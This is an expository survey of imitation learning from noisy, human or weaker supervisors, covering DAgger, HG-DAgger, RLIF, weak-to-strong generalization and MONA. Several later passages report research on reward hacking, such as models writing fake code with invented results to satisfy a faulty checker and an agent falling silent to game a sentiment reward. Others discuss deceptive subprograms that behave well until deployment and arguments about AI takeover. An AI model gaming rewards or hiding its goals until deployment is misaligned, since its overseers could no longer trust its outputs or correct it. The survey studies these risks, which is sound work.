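In Sriraman and colleagues' first test, a small transformer had to add 31 digits from 0 to 6, modulo 7, and write the running total after each. At each step, the noisy expert had a 0.2 probability of writing a random digit in place of the total, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. About 0.3 per cent of its runs contained no error. Cloning and two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million of these runs, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. When the expert made no errors, cloning learned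 fastest.

The tested versions of NAIL used gradient descent instead of keeping a weight for every policy. They differ from standard distillation mainly in that the student always picks its most probable token during training instead of sampling. This matters because the expert's labels also became random after any mistake by the student, so a student that sampled its tokens often received random labels. Sriraman and colleagues describe this noise as pessimistic, and it suits their method particularly well.

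The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher, which had 1 billion parameters, solved 59.9 per cent of them at a temperature of 1 and none at a temperature of 4, where its output often degenerated into random characters. But raising the temperature never changes which token is most probable, so the noisy teacher's probabilities still contained the better policy. Before training, the student solved 9.1 per cent of the problems. Cloning and standard distillation from the noisy teacher reduced this to zero, while at least one version of NAIL raised it. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the other version also did.

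In these models the noise stays within fixed limits wherever the learner goes, but real teachers can get worse in the states that a student's errors produce. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined 85 wrong solutions by a student to problems that the teacher could usually solve, and had the teacher take over after longer and longer parts of each solution. The teacher's share of correct answers fell from 82 to 29 per cent, while the share that repeated the student's wrong answer rose from 1 to 35 per cent. By then the student's mistake was more common overall than the right answer, so a learner that followed the teacher's most frequent answer would often have confirmed its own error.

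### Errors the expert makes consistently

If a driver brakes too late at every bend, a learner that drops all of the driver's occasional slips still brakes too late, because late braking is part of the driver's underlying policy. No one can detect such an error from the labels alone.

Following the expert's most frequent action can even make consistent errors worse. Suppose an expert choosing between two options is right 90 per cent of the time in four states out of five, but only 40 per cent of the time in the fifth, for an average of 80 per cent. A learner that follows the majority is always right in the first four states and always wrong in the fifth, so it also averages 80 per cent. Its loss in the fifth state, where the expert was sometimes right, cancels its gain from dropping the expert's occasional errors in the other four.

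Adding experts helps only if they make different errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar errors as they become more capable. People can also agree and be wrong. In one test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 per cent accurate.

Research on reinforcement learning has found a similar difference between random and systematic errors in the program that checks the learner's answers. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors only slow learning as long as the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. If it is more likely to accept a wrong answer, learning goes in the wrong direction. This threshold plays the same role as the condition η(1 + ρ) < 1.

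Systematic errors can do harm well above that threshold, because the learner can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected final accuracy. The same was true when the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

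Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer that was close enough, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any text containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the models learned to write fake code with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the checker's initial error rate doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

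### Students that know more than their supervisors

A learner that already knows something about the task can draw on that knowledge as well as on the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong pretrained models on labels produced by weaker ones. In one test, a weak image classifier was right 56.6 per cent of the time. A stronger model reached 64.2 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels and 74.9 per cent when trained on correct ones. Training on the weak labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels, or about 42 per cent.

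On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. Recovery on chess puzzles ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40 per cent when supervisor and student were closer in size. Recovery was only about 10 per cent on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if they repeated some of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training. Stopping at the peak would have increased recovery on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues would expect plain training on unlimited weakly labeled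 data to produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor, including its errors.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a small model's errors are hard for a large one to predict, and warn that human errors may be easier for future models to predict. They improved results by adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this increased median recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

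*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that distilling a weaker teacher directly into a stronger student pulls the student towards the teacher's lower ability. It instead proposes training the student on the difference between a stronger and a weaker small model, which resembles the extrapolation method of Yang and colleagues.

For linear students, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe exactly which errors get through. In the simplest case, the student copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and drops the rest. Its mean squared error is then

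A + (mean square of the part it can represent),

where A is the error it would have with correct labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The most accurate supervisor may therefore not be the best one to learn from. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for another linear model, in which the student filters out much of the teacher's random error, while whatever the teacher can't represent sets a ceiling on the student's performance.

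No amount of unlabelled data can show whether a student does better or worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai constructed two cases in which the supervisors give identical labels and the trained students are identical, but the correct answers differ. In one case, the first supervisor has an error of 11.25 and its student has an error of 8.25. In the other, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. Comparing several supervisors shows where they differ, but can't reveal an error they all share. A limited number of correct labels can. The number needed to choose among the supervisors depends on how many differences between their students remain unresolved, and doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation.

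## Human experts in practice: labels, interventions and corrections

In many of the experiments so far, the expert was a program, such as a planner or a larger language model. Programs come close to what the theorems require of an expert:

- The expert can say what it would do in any state the learner reaches.
- All its answers come from one fixed policy, whose cost J(π_E) appears in the bound.
- It can recover from the learner's mistakes at a moderate cost, since otherwise the recoverability constant u is large.
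- For AggreVaTe, it also finishes the run after every trial action, or estimates the remaining cost.

*Interactive Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture slides, describes access to the expert at any time and in any state as the key assumption, and notes that this is expensive when the expert is a person. Another difficulty is that people who label actions don't always choose the actions they would take at the controls.

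### Labelling actions that someone else carries out

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) used DAgger to train a small drone to fly through a forest using a single camera. After the first round, a pilot labeled the correct turns with a joystick while the learner flew the drone.

The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but not how sharply, because the joystick had no visible effect. As a result, the pilot often turned too hard, so the researchers added a line to the camera image that showed roughly where the current joystick position would take the drone.

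Reaction time also affected the labels. The drone received about ten commands per second, so a pilot who needs half a second to respond to a sudden turn gives the right label five commands late. The pilot could label recordings played at a third of normal speed, which would shorten such a delay to less than two commands.

After three rounds, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures in a park with few trees and about 40 metres in a dense wood. The pilot had flown more than 220 metres in the park without hitting a tree and averaged about 80 metres between failures in the wood. Imperfect labels are only one possible reason for the difference, because 29 per cent of the drone's failures in the park happened when the camera's field of view was too narrow.

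Labelling errors also change the meaning of DAgger's bound. The theorem compares the learner with the policy that the labels describe, even if nobody flies that way. If a pilot flies well but over-steers when labelling, J(π_E) is the cost of a policy that over-steers at every tree, and the pilot's own flying record is weak evidence of that cost.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) measured how far the two kinds of behaviour differ. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's runs. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to show what the robot should have done.

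Neural networks trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for those trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled runs. Afterwards, five of the students gave new demonstrations and then tried to reproduce their actions through the labelling screen. The correlation between their demonstrated actions and their labels was 0.60 for the arm's rotation and only 0.22 for its extension. The screen displayed the size of each suggested movement, so a visual aid alone doesn't guarantee consistent labels. The study covers one task and a few people, so it can't show how common the problem is.

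The labelled states may also have been harder to learn from. The robot's mistakes took it to places where it had to back up or change direction quickly, which the demonstrations rarely required. On held-out data similar to their own training data, the networks trained with labels had an average error of 3.4 millimetres in the arm's extension, compared with 2.1 millimetres for those trained on demonstrations alone.

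In simulated grid worlds, where a program gave perfect labels, DAgger outperformed learning from demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear model. The two methods did equally well when the learner was flexible enough to represent the expert. Replacing labels at random with a probability of 0.3 slowed both methods but didn't stop them from matching the expert, which fits the noisy-expert theory. Unlike this random noise, over-steering is a consistent error, so more data won't average it out.

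More labels may also fail to correct a bad start. In a three-step task that Laskey and colleagues constructed, the learner must go either left at every step or right at every step. The expert goes left first. This usually leads to a region where the expert keeps going left, but one time in four a slip leads to another region, where the expert goes right twice. Always going left disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run on average, while always going right disagrees once.

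Suppose DAgger starts with a single demonstration, which happens to contain the slip. The demonstration's labels are left, right, right, so the learner learns to always go right. Each of the learner's runs then enters the second region and receives the same three labels, so its policy never changes. With enough demonstrations, behaviour cloning learns to go left. DAgger's theorem still holds, because always going right is the best available policy on the states DAgger collected. DAgger is much less likely to get stuck this way if it starts with more demonstrations.

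Even a careful person may not follow a single fixed policy. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act on memory as well as on what they see, so they may respond differently to the same state at different times. Including recent history in the state can solve this if the learner has access to the same history. The drone's controller, for example, received a summary of its previous commands.

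### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger's mixed policy gives the expert some control, but at ten decisions per second and β_i = 0.5, control would switch between expert and learner about five times a second. To a human driver, this would feel like a steering wheel that responds late or not at all. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) notes that people change their behaviour to adapt to such delays, and that pilots who sense a loss of authority often overcorrect.

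In their method, human-gated DAgger, the person decides who is in control:

1. The learner starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations.
2. It drives while the person watches.
3. When the person thinks the car is in danger, they take the wheel, drive back to a safe state without interruption and return control to the learner.
4. The person's actions while in control join the dataset. The learner's own driving does not.
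5. The learner retrains on all the data, and the next round begins at step 2.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to avoid. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner's share of control grew. They suspect that the driver's labels got worse as the car responded less to the wheel.

Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. In the tests, the behaviour-cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They caution that there was too little test driving for firm statistical conclusions.

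A person who chooses when to take over also chooses which states get labels, which weakens the no-regret guarantee. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, show that the usual argument then covers only the recoveries. The learner may copy every recovery perfectly and still need constant rescuing. If the person is in control for 20 of 100 steps, perfect agreement on those 20 does not limit how badly the learner performs on the other 80.

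The performance difference lemma shows what would fill the gap. Suppose that the person takes over whenever the learner's action would add more than δ to the remaining cost, and never otherwise. Let p be the share of steps at which this would happen if the learner drove alone. Each of these steps adds at most u to the cost, and every other step adds at most δ, so

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T(δ + pu).

For T = 100, δ = 0.01, u = 3 and p = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 4. If the person tolerates a loss of 0.2 per step, the bound allows an extra cost of 20 even when the learner never triggers a takeover. A person who watches for danger may tolerate many such losses, because mistakes like driving too slowly are rarely alarming. The share p is also hard to measure in training, since each takeover changes the rest of the run.

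Takeovers help with the requirement that the expert can recover, because they keep the learner away from states where recovery is impossible. In the drone study, the pilot could take control or force a landing to prevent a crash, so the data left out some states that DAgger would normally include. Ross and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds as long as the learner can learn a policy that stays in the safe region.

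This depends on the person acting in time. Kelly and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for tasks in which people can't quickly recognise danger and respond. For robots that handle objects, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. A person who takes over after that can't demonstrate a recovery.

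### What a takeover reveals about cost

The takeovers in HG-DAgger are easier for a human driver than those AggreVaTe requires, because the driver chooses when to take over and soon hands back control. They indicate whether the driver thought the situation had become too risky, but they don't measure the cost-to-go Q_E.

Spencer and colleagues also use the times when the person does nothing. Their algorithm, EIL, learns a function that assigns a cost score to each action in each state, and the learner chooses the action with the lowest score. Suppose that a person takes over after 50 steps. In their car experiments, training would treat the run as follows:

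- The first 35 steps were good enough, so their scores should be below a threshold.
- The last 15 steps before the takeover led to trouble, so their scores should be above it.
- While the person is in control, the person's action should have the lowest score in each state.

Spencer and colleagues chose a length of 15 steps for the middle stretch because the car planned 15 steps ahead. A different robot or a slower person might need a different length.

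Like DAgger, the algorithm retrains on all the data after each round, and it has a similar no-regret guarantee. The guarantee covers how often the learner leaves the region the person finds acceptable, as well as how well it copies recoveries. Unlike DAgger's labels, this standard doesn't penalize the learner for acting differently from the expert, but it also doesn't reward driving that is better than acceptable.

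In a test with a real car a tenth of normal size, a person taught several learners to take a sharp corner.

| Method | Steps under human control before collisions stopped | Jerkiness of final steering | Average distance from obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not achieved in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 0.0217 | 0.44 |
| EIL | 311 | 0.0135 | 0.40 |
| Human driver | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 |

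HG-DAgger needed less human driving than EIL to avoid collisions, but its final policy weaved. Its training data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the person did not intervene. Neither learner steered as smoothly as the person or kept as far from obstacles.

In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the expert took over. An expert who intervened too often kept the learner from making informative mistakes, while one who rarely intervened gave it too little feedback. In another test, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly from this expert at first but soon stopped improving. The researchers expect a novice human supervisor to have a similar effect.

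*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) goes further and doesn't require the person's actions to be good at all. It assigns a cost of 1 to the action just before each takeover and 0 to every other action, then uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm to look for a policy with a low total cost. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, imitation teaches the car to brake hard at the last moment, whereas RLIF teaches it to avoid getting so close.

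This is useful when people can recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. Luo and colleagues represent the person by two policies: π_E, which the person follows when in control, and π_ref, whose cost-to-go the person uses to judge the learner. For costs that shrink by a factor γ with each step, their bound is

J(π̂) ≤ min{ J(π_E), J(π_ref) } + δε/(1 − γ).

Here δ is how much worse the learner's action must be than the expert's, by the judge's standard, before the person is likely to take over. The rate ε is the higher of the learner's two rates of disagreement, one with π_E and one with π_ref. If the person judges better than they drive, the comparator is π_ref, the better policy.

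One of the theorem's assumptions limits this advantage. The theorem holds for every policy that minimises takeovers, and Luo and colleagues assume that the expert's own policy, π_E, also does so. J(π_E) can therefore exceed J(π_ref) by at most the error term. Unless that term is large, the bound covers only people who can perform the task nearly as well as they can judge it.

The experiments included experts much worse than that. In simulation, a trained value function determined when to interrupt, and a separate policy, often a deliberately weak one, then took control. A score of 100 corresponds to a strong reference policy.

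| Task | Expert | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 | 54 |
| Same task, weak expert | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 | 54 |
| Walking, weak expert | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopping, weak expert | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 | 65 |

With weak experts, RLIF far outperformed both the expert and the other methods in walking and hopping. Random takeovers gave much worse results, so most of the useful information came from the timing of the takeovers. Performance also fell when Luo and colleagues made the judge less accurate. But behaviour cloning outperformed all three weak experts too, so these tests provided some useful information beyond the expert's actions and the takeovers.

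A person supervised two further tests on a real robot arm. After six rounds and about 20 minutes of training, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every trial. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of trials. These results show that human takeovers can supply a usable training signal, but the success rates alone don't establish that the robot outperformed its operator.

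### Corrections followed by reinforcement learning

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Their method, Recap, described in *π\*0.6*, starts with demonstrations. The robot then practises while people judge whether each run succeeded and sometimes take over to correct mistakes. Recap combines these corrections with rewards for the outcome of each run.

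Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a failed run incurs a large extra penalty. A second model learns to predict the remaining penalty from the current images. Suppose it predicts 300, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The prediction has fallen by 80 in 50 steps, which is 30 more than expected. If this difference exceeds a threshold, the action is labelled "good" in the training data, and otherwise "bad". The robot's policy learns from both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input that is always set to "good" when the policy is used.

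In the ideal case, the new policy is at least as good as the mixture of people and earlier learners that produced the data. This resembles AggreVaTe's one step of improvement, except that the starting point includes earlier learners. As practice runs accumulate, the predicted costs increasingly depend on how the learner would finish the task.

Corrections are an exception, because training marks them all as good whatever their predicted saving. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if people always correct the robot well. They also warn that, contrary to the theory behind DAgger, corrections alone are unlikely to fix every problem. Taking over disrupts the task, even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and corrections don't improve subtle aspects of performance such as overall speed. They say corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have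 found by itself.

The researchers measured throughput, the number of successful runs per hour, which reflects both speed and reliability. Training on data from the robot's practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate in making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations only. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent in every main task except varied laundry.

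For three tasks, Amin and colleagues specify how much of the practice involved corrections.

| Task | Practice data in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 runs, no corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 runs, no corrections | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 runs without corrections, 360 with | Throughput doubled, about 90% success in folding and in labelling the box |

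In the two T-shirt tasks, rewards account for all the improvement during practice. The second round of the first task mainly increased speed, which human takeovers would be unlikely to do. At a constant success rate, a 50 per cent rise in throughput means each run takes a third less time.

The gain on the boxes came from corrections and rewards together. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. The main experiments don't include a robot trained on the corrections alone, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. The same is true of the large gains in espresso-making and varied laundry, if corrections were part of the practice there too.

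Amin and colleagues say that one purpose of this kind of training is to exceed the speed and robustness of human operators. However, their main results compare the robot only with earlier versions and other training methods. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and assembled boxes for use in a factory, but neither result shows whether it was faster or more reliable than the people who had controlled it.

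Even without corrections, the robot needed people during practice to reset the scene between attempts and decide whether each run had succeeded. The step count was the only part of the reward that required no human judgement.

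## What the limit implies when the overseer is less capable than the learner

In most of the robot experiments, the person could do the task better than the learner. The reverse is true when a club player oversees a program that plays chess better than any human. Training still rewards the learner for agreeing with the overseer, or for choosing actions that would work out well if the overseer took over. The guarantee compares the learner's cost with the overseer's, so it does not cover any ability the learner has beyond the overseer's, apart from AggreVaTe's one step of improvement.

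The theorems still hold when the overseer is less capable than the learner, because none of them requires the expert to be better. Cheng and Boots point out that the expert can be any policy, even the learner's initial one. But the guarantee is nearly useless when the overseer is weak. Suppose the overseer's cost is 20 and the learner's cost before training is 5. Once the error terms have vanished, the theorem guarantees a cost of at most 20. The learner already met that bound before training, and would still meet it if training tripled its cost to 15.

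### How training can make a better learner worse

In the three-state example, the expert goes left and incurs a cost of 0.6, while the best policy goes right and takes the zero-cost action at b. Suppose the learner already follows the best policy, so its cost is zero.

DAgger's first run visits the start and b. The expert labels the start "left" and labels b with its own action. Both labels differ from the learner's choices, so retraining changes both decisions. The next run goes left to a, the expert labels that state too, and the learner ends up with a cost of 0.6. AggreVaTe again records costs of 0.6 for left and 0.8 for right, so its learner goes left and incurs a cost of 0.5. It has still learned the zero-cost action at b but no longer goes there.

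Both algorithms are working as designed. In AggreVaTe's data, the recorded cost of going left is 0.2 lower than that of going right, so a learner that kept going right would have a regret of 0.2 per run, even though its actual cost would be 0.6 below the expert's. A no-regret method therefore has to give up the better policy. If the learner's own initial policy were used as the expert, the recorded cost of going right would be 0 and AggreVaTe would not change the learner's policy.

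Even the first small update can do damage. Moving all the learner's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the expert's raises the cost from 0 to about 0.12, and moving them halfway raises it to about 0.48. The analysis by Sabbaghi and colleagues implies that a step towards the expert can't help a learner that is already optimal, because no action can lower its cost.

Their experiments used teachers that were stronger or better informed than the student, so they don't measure how much a weak teacher lowers a strong student's performance. The weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues are closer to this case. In those experiments, a strong student's accuracy often fell late in training.

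### When judging is easier than doing

An overseer may be able to judge an action without being able to carry out what should follow. AggreVaTe allows for this, since Ross and Bagnell mention that the expert can state the cost-to-go instead of demonstrating it. An overseer who knows about the zero-cost action at b could then assign going right a cost-to-go of 0, assuming the learner will finish the run, even if the overseer would have chosen badly at b.

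In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways for an overseer to evaluate a learner's action. The overseer can predict how it would complete the task itself, or how useful the action would be if the learner continued. The researchers expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than producing and executing one.

The bookkeeping behind the performance difference lemma shows what such a price has to satisfy. Let F(s) be the overseer's prediction of the remaining cost in state s, with F = 0 at the end of the run. For any policy π,

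J(π) = E[ F(s_1) ] + Σ_{t=1}^{T} E[ C(s_t,a_t) + F(s_{t+1}) − F(s_t) ].

Each term in the sum is the amount by which one step's cost plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction. For example, if the overseer predicts 0 at b but the learner takes the action that costs 0.8, the sum grows by 0.8. If the learner always finds an action that keeps this excess at or below zero on average, its total cost is at most F(s_1). The learner is then measured against the overseer's prediction, which may be far lower than any cost the overseer could achieve.

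Scoring actions by their predicted results works best when wrong predictions are discovered quickly. Someone who could never have found a proof can often check it line by line, and will see that it fails at the first bad line. In Go, a wrong prediction can take longer to discover. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer who scored moves by predicting their results would have discouraged it.

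If the overseer can estimate to within e the cost of taking each action and then continuing optimally, a learner that always picks the action with the lowest estimate comes within 2eT of the optimal cost. For T = 100 and e = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 2. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the learner is optimal when e = 0. At the start of the three-state example, the correct costs are 0.5 for left and 0 for right, so the learner still goes right as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.25.

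### Overseers with assistants

Developers can also make the overseer stronger. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed capability amplification, in which a person makes decisions with the help of several copies of the current learner. A new learner trains on those decisions, and its copies become the assistants in the next round. The comparator in each round is the person and the assistants working together.

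Let J_k be the learner's cost after round k. Suppose the assisted overseer's cost is lower by g_k, and imitating it adds an error e_k. Then

J_{k+1} ≤ J_k − g_k + e_k.

If the learner starts at a cost of 20 and assistance lowers that cost by 3 per round, whether the bound falls or rises depends on how well each learner copies the team. With u = 2, T = 100 and ε_N = 0.01, DAgger's error term is 2, so the bound falls by 1 per round and reaches 15 after five rounds. With ε_N = 0.02, the error term is 4 and the bound rises by 1 per round.

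The gains may also shrink, because the assistants' mistakes can carry over into the decisions they assist. Suppose each decision relies on ten answers, and a single wrong answer makes the decision wrong. If the assistants err at a rate of 0.001 and imitation adds another 0.001, the next learner's error rate can be as high as 0.011, and the following learner's as high as 0.111. After one more round the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the error rate.

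If the person catches 95 per cent of the bad answers, each round multiplies the error rate by 0.5 instead of 10, and the rate never exceeds 0.002. Amplification therefore needs an overseer who removes errors faster than combining answers multiplies them. Asking a second assistant to check the first helps less if both make the same mistakes, as capable language models tend to do.

### Labels in unfamiliar states

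A stronger learner reaches states that the overseer has never had to handle. Suppose a drone can fly sideways through a narrow gap, but a human pilot who took over partway through would crash, at a cost of 50, whatever the drone's next command was. Q_E is then 50 for every command, including the only one that would take the learner through the gap, so AggreVaTe records no difference between that command and the others. DAgger's label would be the pilot's guess at the right command.

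The recoverability constant doesn't reflect this problem, because no action in this state adds to the cost once the pilot takes over. The overseer's own cost, J(π_E), doesn't reflect it either, because the pilot would never fly into such a position.

If the pilot guesses at random between two commands in 20 of the 100 states in a run, every policy disagrees with half of those labels on average. ε_N is then at least 0.1, and if other states set u to 2, the bound adds 20 to the pilot's cost. Consistent guesses are worse in one respect, because ε_N can be zero even when the advice is wrong every time. For example, if the pilot always pulls back on the stick out of habit, a learner can match every label.

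### The limit as a protection

Some researchers regard closeness to a human overseer as an advantage, because a learner that acts like a person should also avoid what no person would do. DAgger's theorem supports a version of this idea. It holds for every cost function, so let the cost of a run be 1 if a particular disaster happens and 0 otherwise. J is then the probability of the disaster and u is at most 1, which gives

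P(disaster with learner) ≤ P(disaster with overseer) + Tε,

where ε is the learner's rate of disagreement on its own states. The overseer doesn't have to foresee the disaster or mention it in any label. But for T = 100, keeping the added risk below one in a million requires an ε below 1 in 100 million.

DAgger also needs many separate runs, and another run may be impossible after a real disaster. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses an imitator that learns during a single run, without restarting. The imitator assigns a weight to each candidate policy and updates the weights by Bayes' rule when it sees the demonstrator act. At every step it considers only the policies with the highest weights. A policy is included if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.

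The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it. Suppose one candidate gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1, and another gives left 0.6 and right 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the demonstrator to decide. It asks less often as the candidates come to agree.

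Their main theorem concerns any event B in the first t steps. Let p be the probability of B if the demonstrator makes every decision. The probability that B happens under the imitator, while the true policy stays among the leading candidates, is at most

t²s / [ ln( t²s / 27p ) − 3 ln ln( 1 + t^{2/3} s^{1/3} / (3p^{1/3}) ) ]³, with s = A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of actions and w is the weight that the demonstrator's policy has at the start. As p approaches zero, so does the bound.

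The theorem assumes that the candidates include the demonstrator's exact policy and that the world responds the same way to an action, whoever chose it. The demonstrator's policy stays among the leading candidates with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the first assumption is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice on choosing α.

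With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.01 and t = 100, the bound is below 1 only if p is less than about 1 in 10^7,400. Even then, the true policy has up to a 10 per cent chance of dropping out of the leading group, in which case the bound doesn't apply. The theorem is useful mainly for things the demonstrator would never do, for which p is zero.

A toy experiment did much better than the worst case. A travel agent chose restaurant features for three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million candidate policies. It consulted the agent 487 times on average over 32,768 time steps, about three-eighths of which included a request. No client left in any of 20 trials. The candidates did include the agent's true policy, as the theorem requires.

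### Would an advanced imitator be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a broader argument without a theorem. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion.

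One of these arguments is that acting optimally is often a simpler idea than acting as a human would, so an imitator might learn to pursue goals optimally. Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data contain much human behaviour that is clearly suboptimal, and an advanced learner should be able to tell the difference. Another argument is that an imitator might continue a story about a superintelligence by acting it out. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of an author wouldn't produce a working plan.

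A third argument concerns deception. Training might produce a network containing a subprogram that has its own goals, imitates people until deployment, and then pursues those goals. During training, the subprogram's only contribution would be to approve the output of the part that predicts human behaviour. A constant "yes" could replace it, so Cohen and Hutter expect training to erode it. They don't consider this argument decisive, because it depends on how the network is built.

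One weakness of the historical premise is that people have never had the means to dominate everyone else, so their record is little evidence of what they would do with such power. A defender can answer that a system trained by imitation learns human plans as well as human motives, and human plans have never been enough to dominate everyone else. That answer is weaker for thousands of copies working together at high speed, which could be powerful even if each copy acted like a person.

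The protection can also disappear if developers train an imitator further to maximise reward. Most leading language models first learn to predict text, then undergo reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty may be a weak constraint in new situations. For example, the policy "act like the human until some unprecedented event, then maximise reward" fits the data before the event as well as the purely human policy does. If describing it takes 20 more bits, a Bayesian imitator still gives it about a millionth of the human policy's weight, however much human data it has seen. Reinforcement learning can then make this unlikely policy likely.

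One experiment tested part of this idea with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a chat and received rewards when the student's replies sounded positive, within a fixed limit on its total divergence from the original model. It learned to say almost nothing, because the student then gave empty replies, which scored as neutral. Under the looser of two limits, a language model acting as judge preferred the original model's behaviour in 88.7 per cent of comparisons. The agent's behaviour was simple, required little divergence from the original model and was unlike a human teacher's, but the experiment was too small to confirm the theory about unprecedented events.

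One proposed remedy is to measure divergence from a cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among its leading candidates, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a language model.

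### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues look for a way to train a learner that can improve on the overseer but keeps to plans the overseer understands. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns high rewards in ways its designers would reject, and they focus on hacks where an early action prepares a later one. Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), trains each action only on its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much it will help later, so rewards that arrive afterwards don't affect the training of earlier actions.

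In terms of costs, the learner picks the action with the lowest sum of C(s,a) and predicted later cost. If the prediction equals the expert's expected cost from the next state, this sum is Q_E(s,a), the same quantity AggreVaTe minimises. Farquhar and colleagues don't make this comparison, but they prove the corresponding result that a perfectly trained MONA policy is at least as good as the expert in every state. They describe this as one step of improvement, whereas imitation gives none.

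AggreVaTe scores an action by letting the expert finish the run and recording the actual cost. MONA's approval, by contrast, must not depend on what actually happens after the action, because otherwise a learner could earn approval through consequences that the overseer didn't understand.

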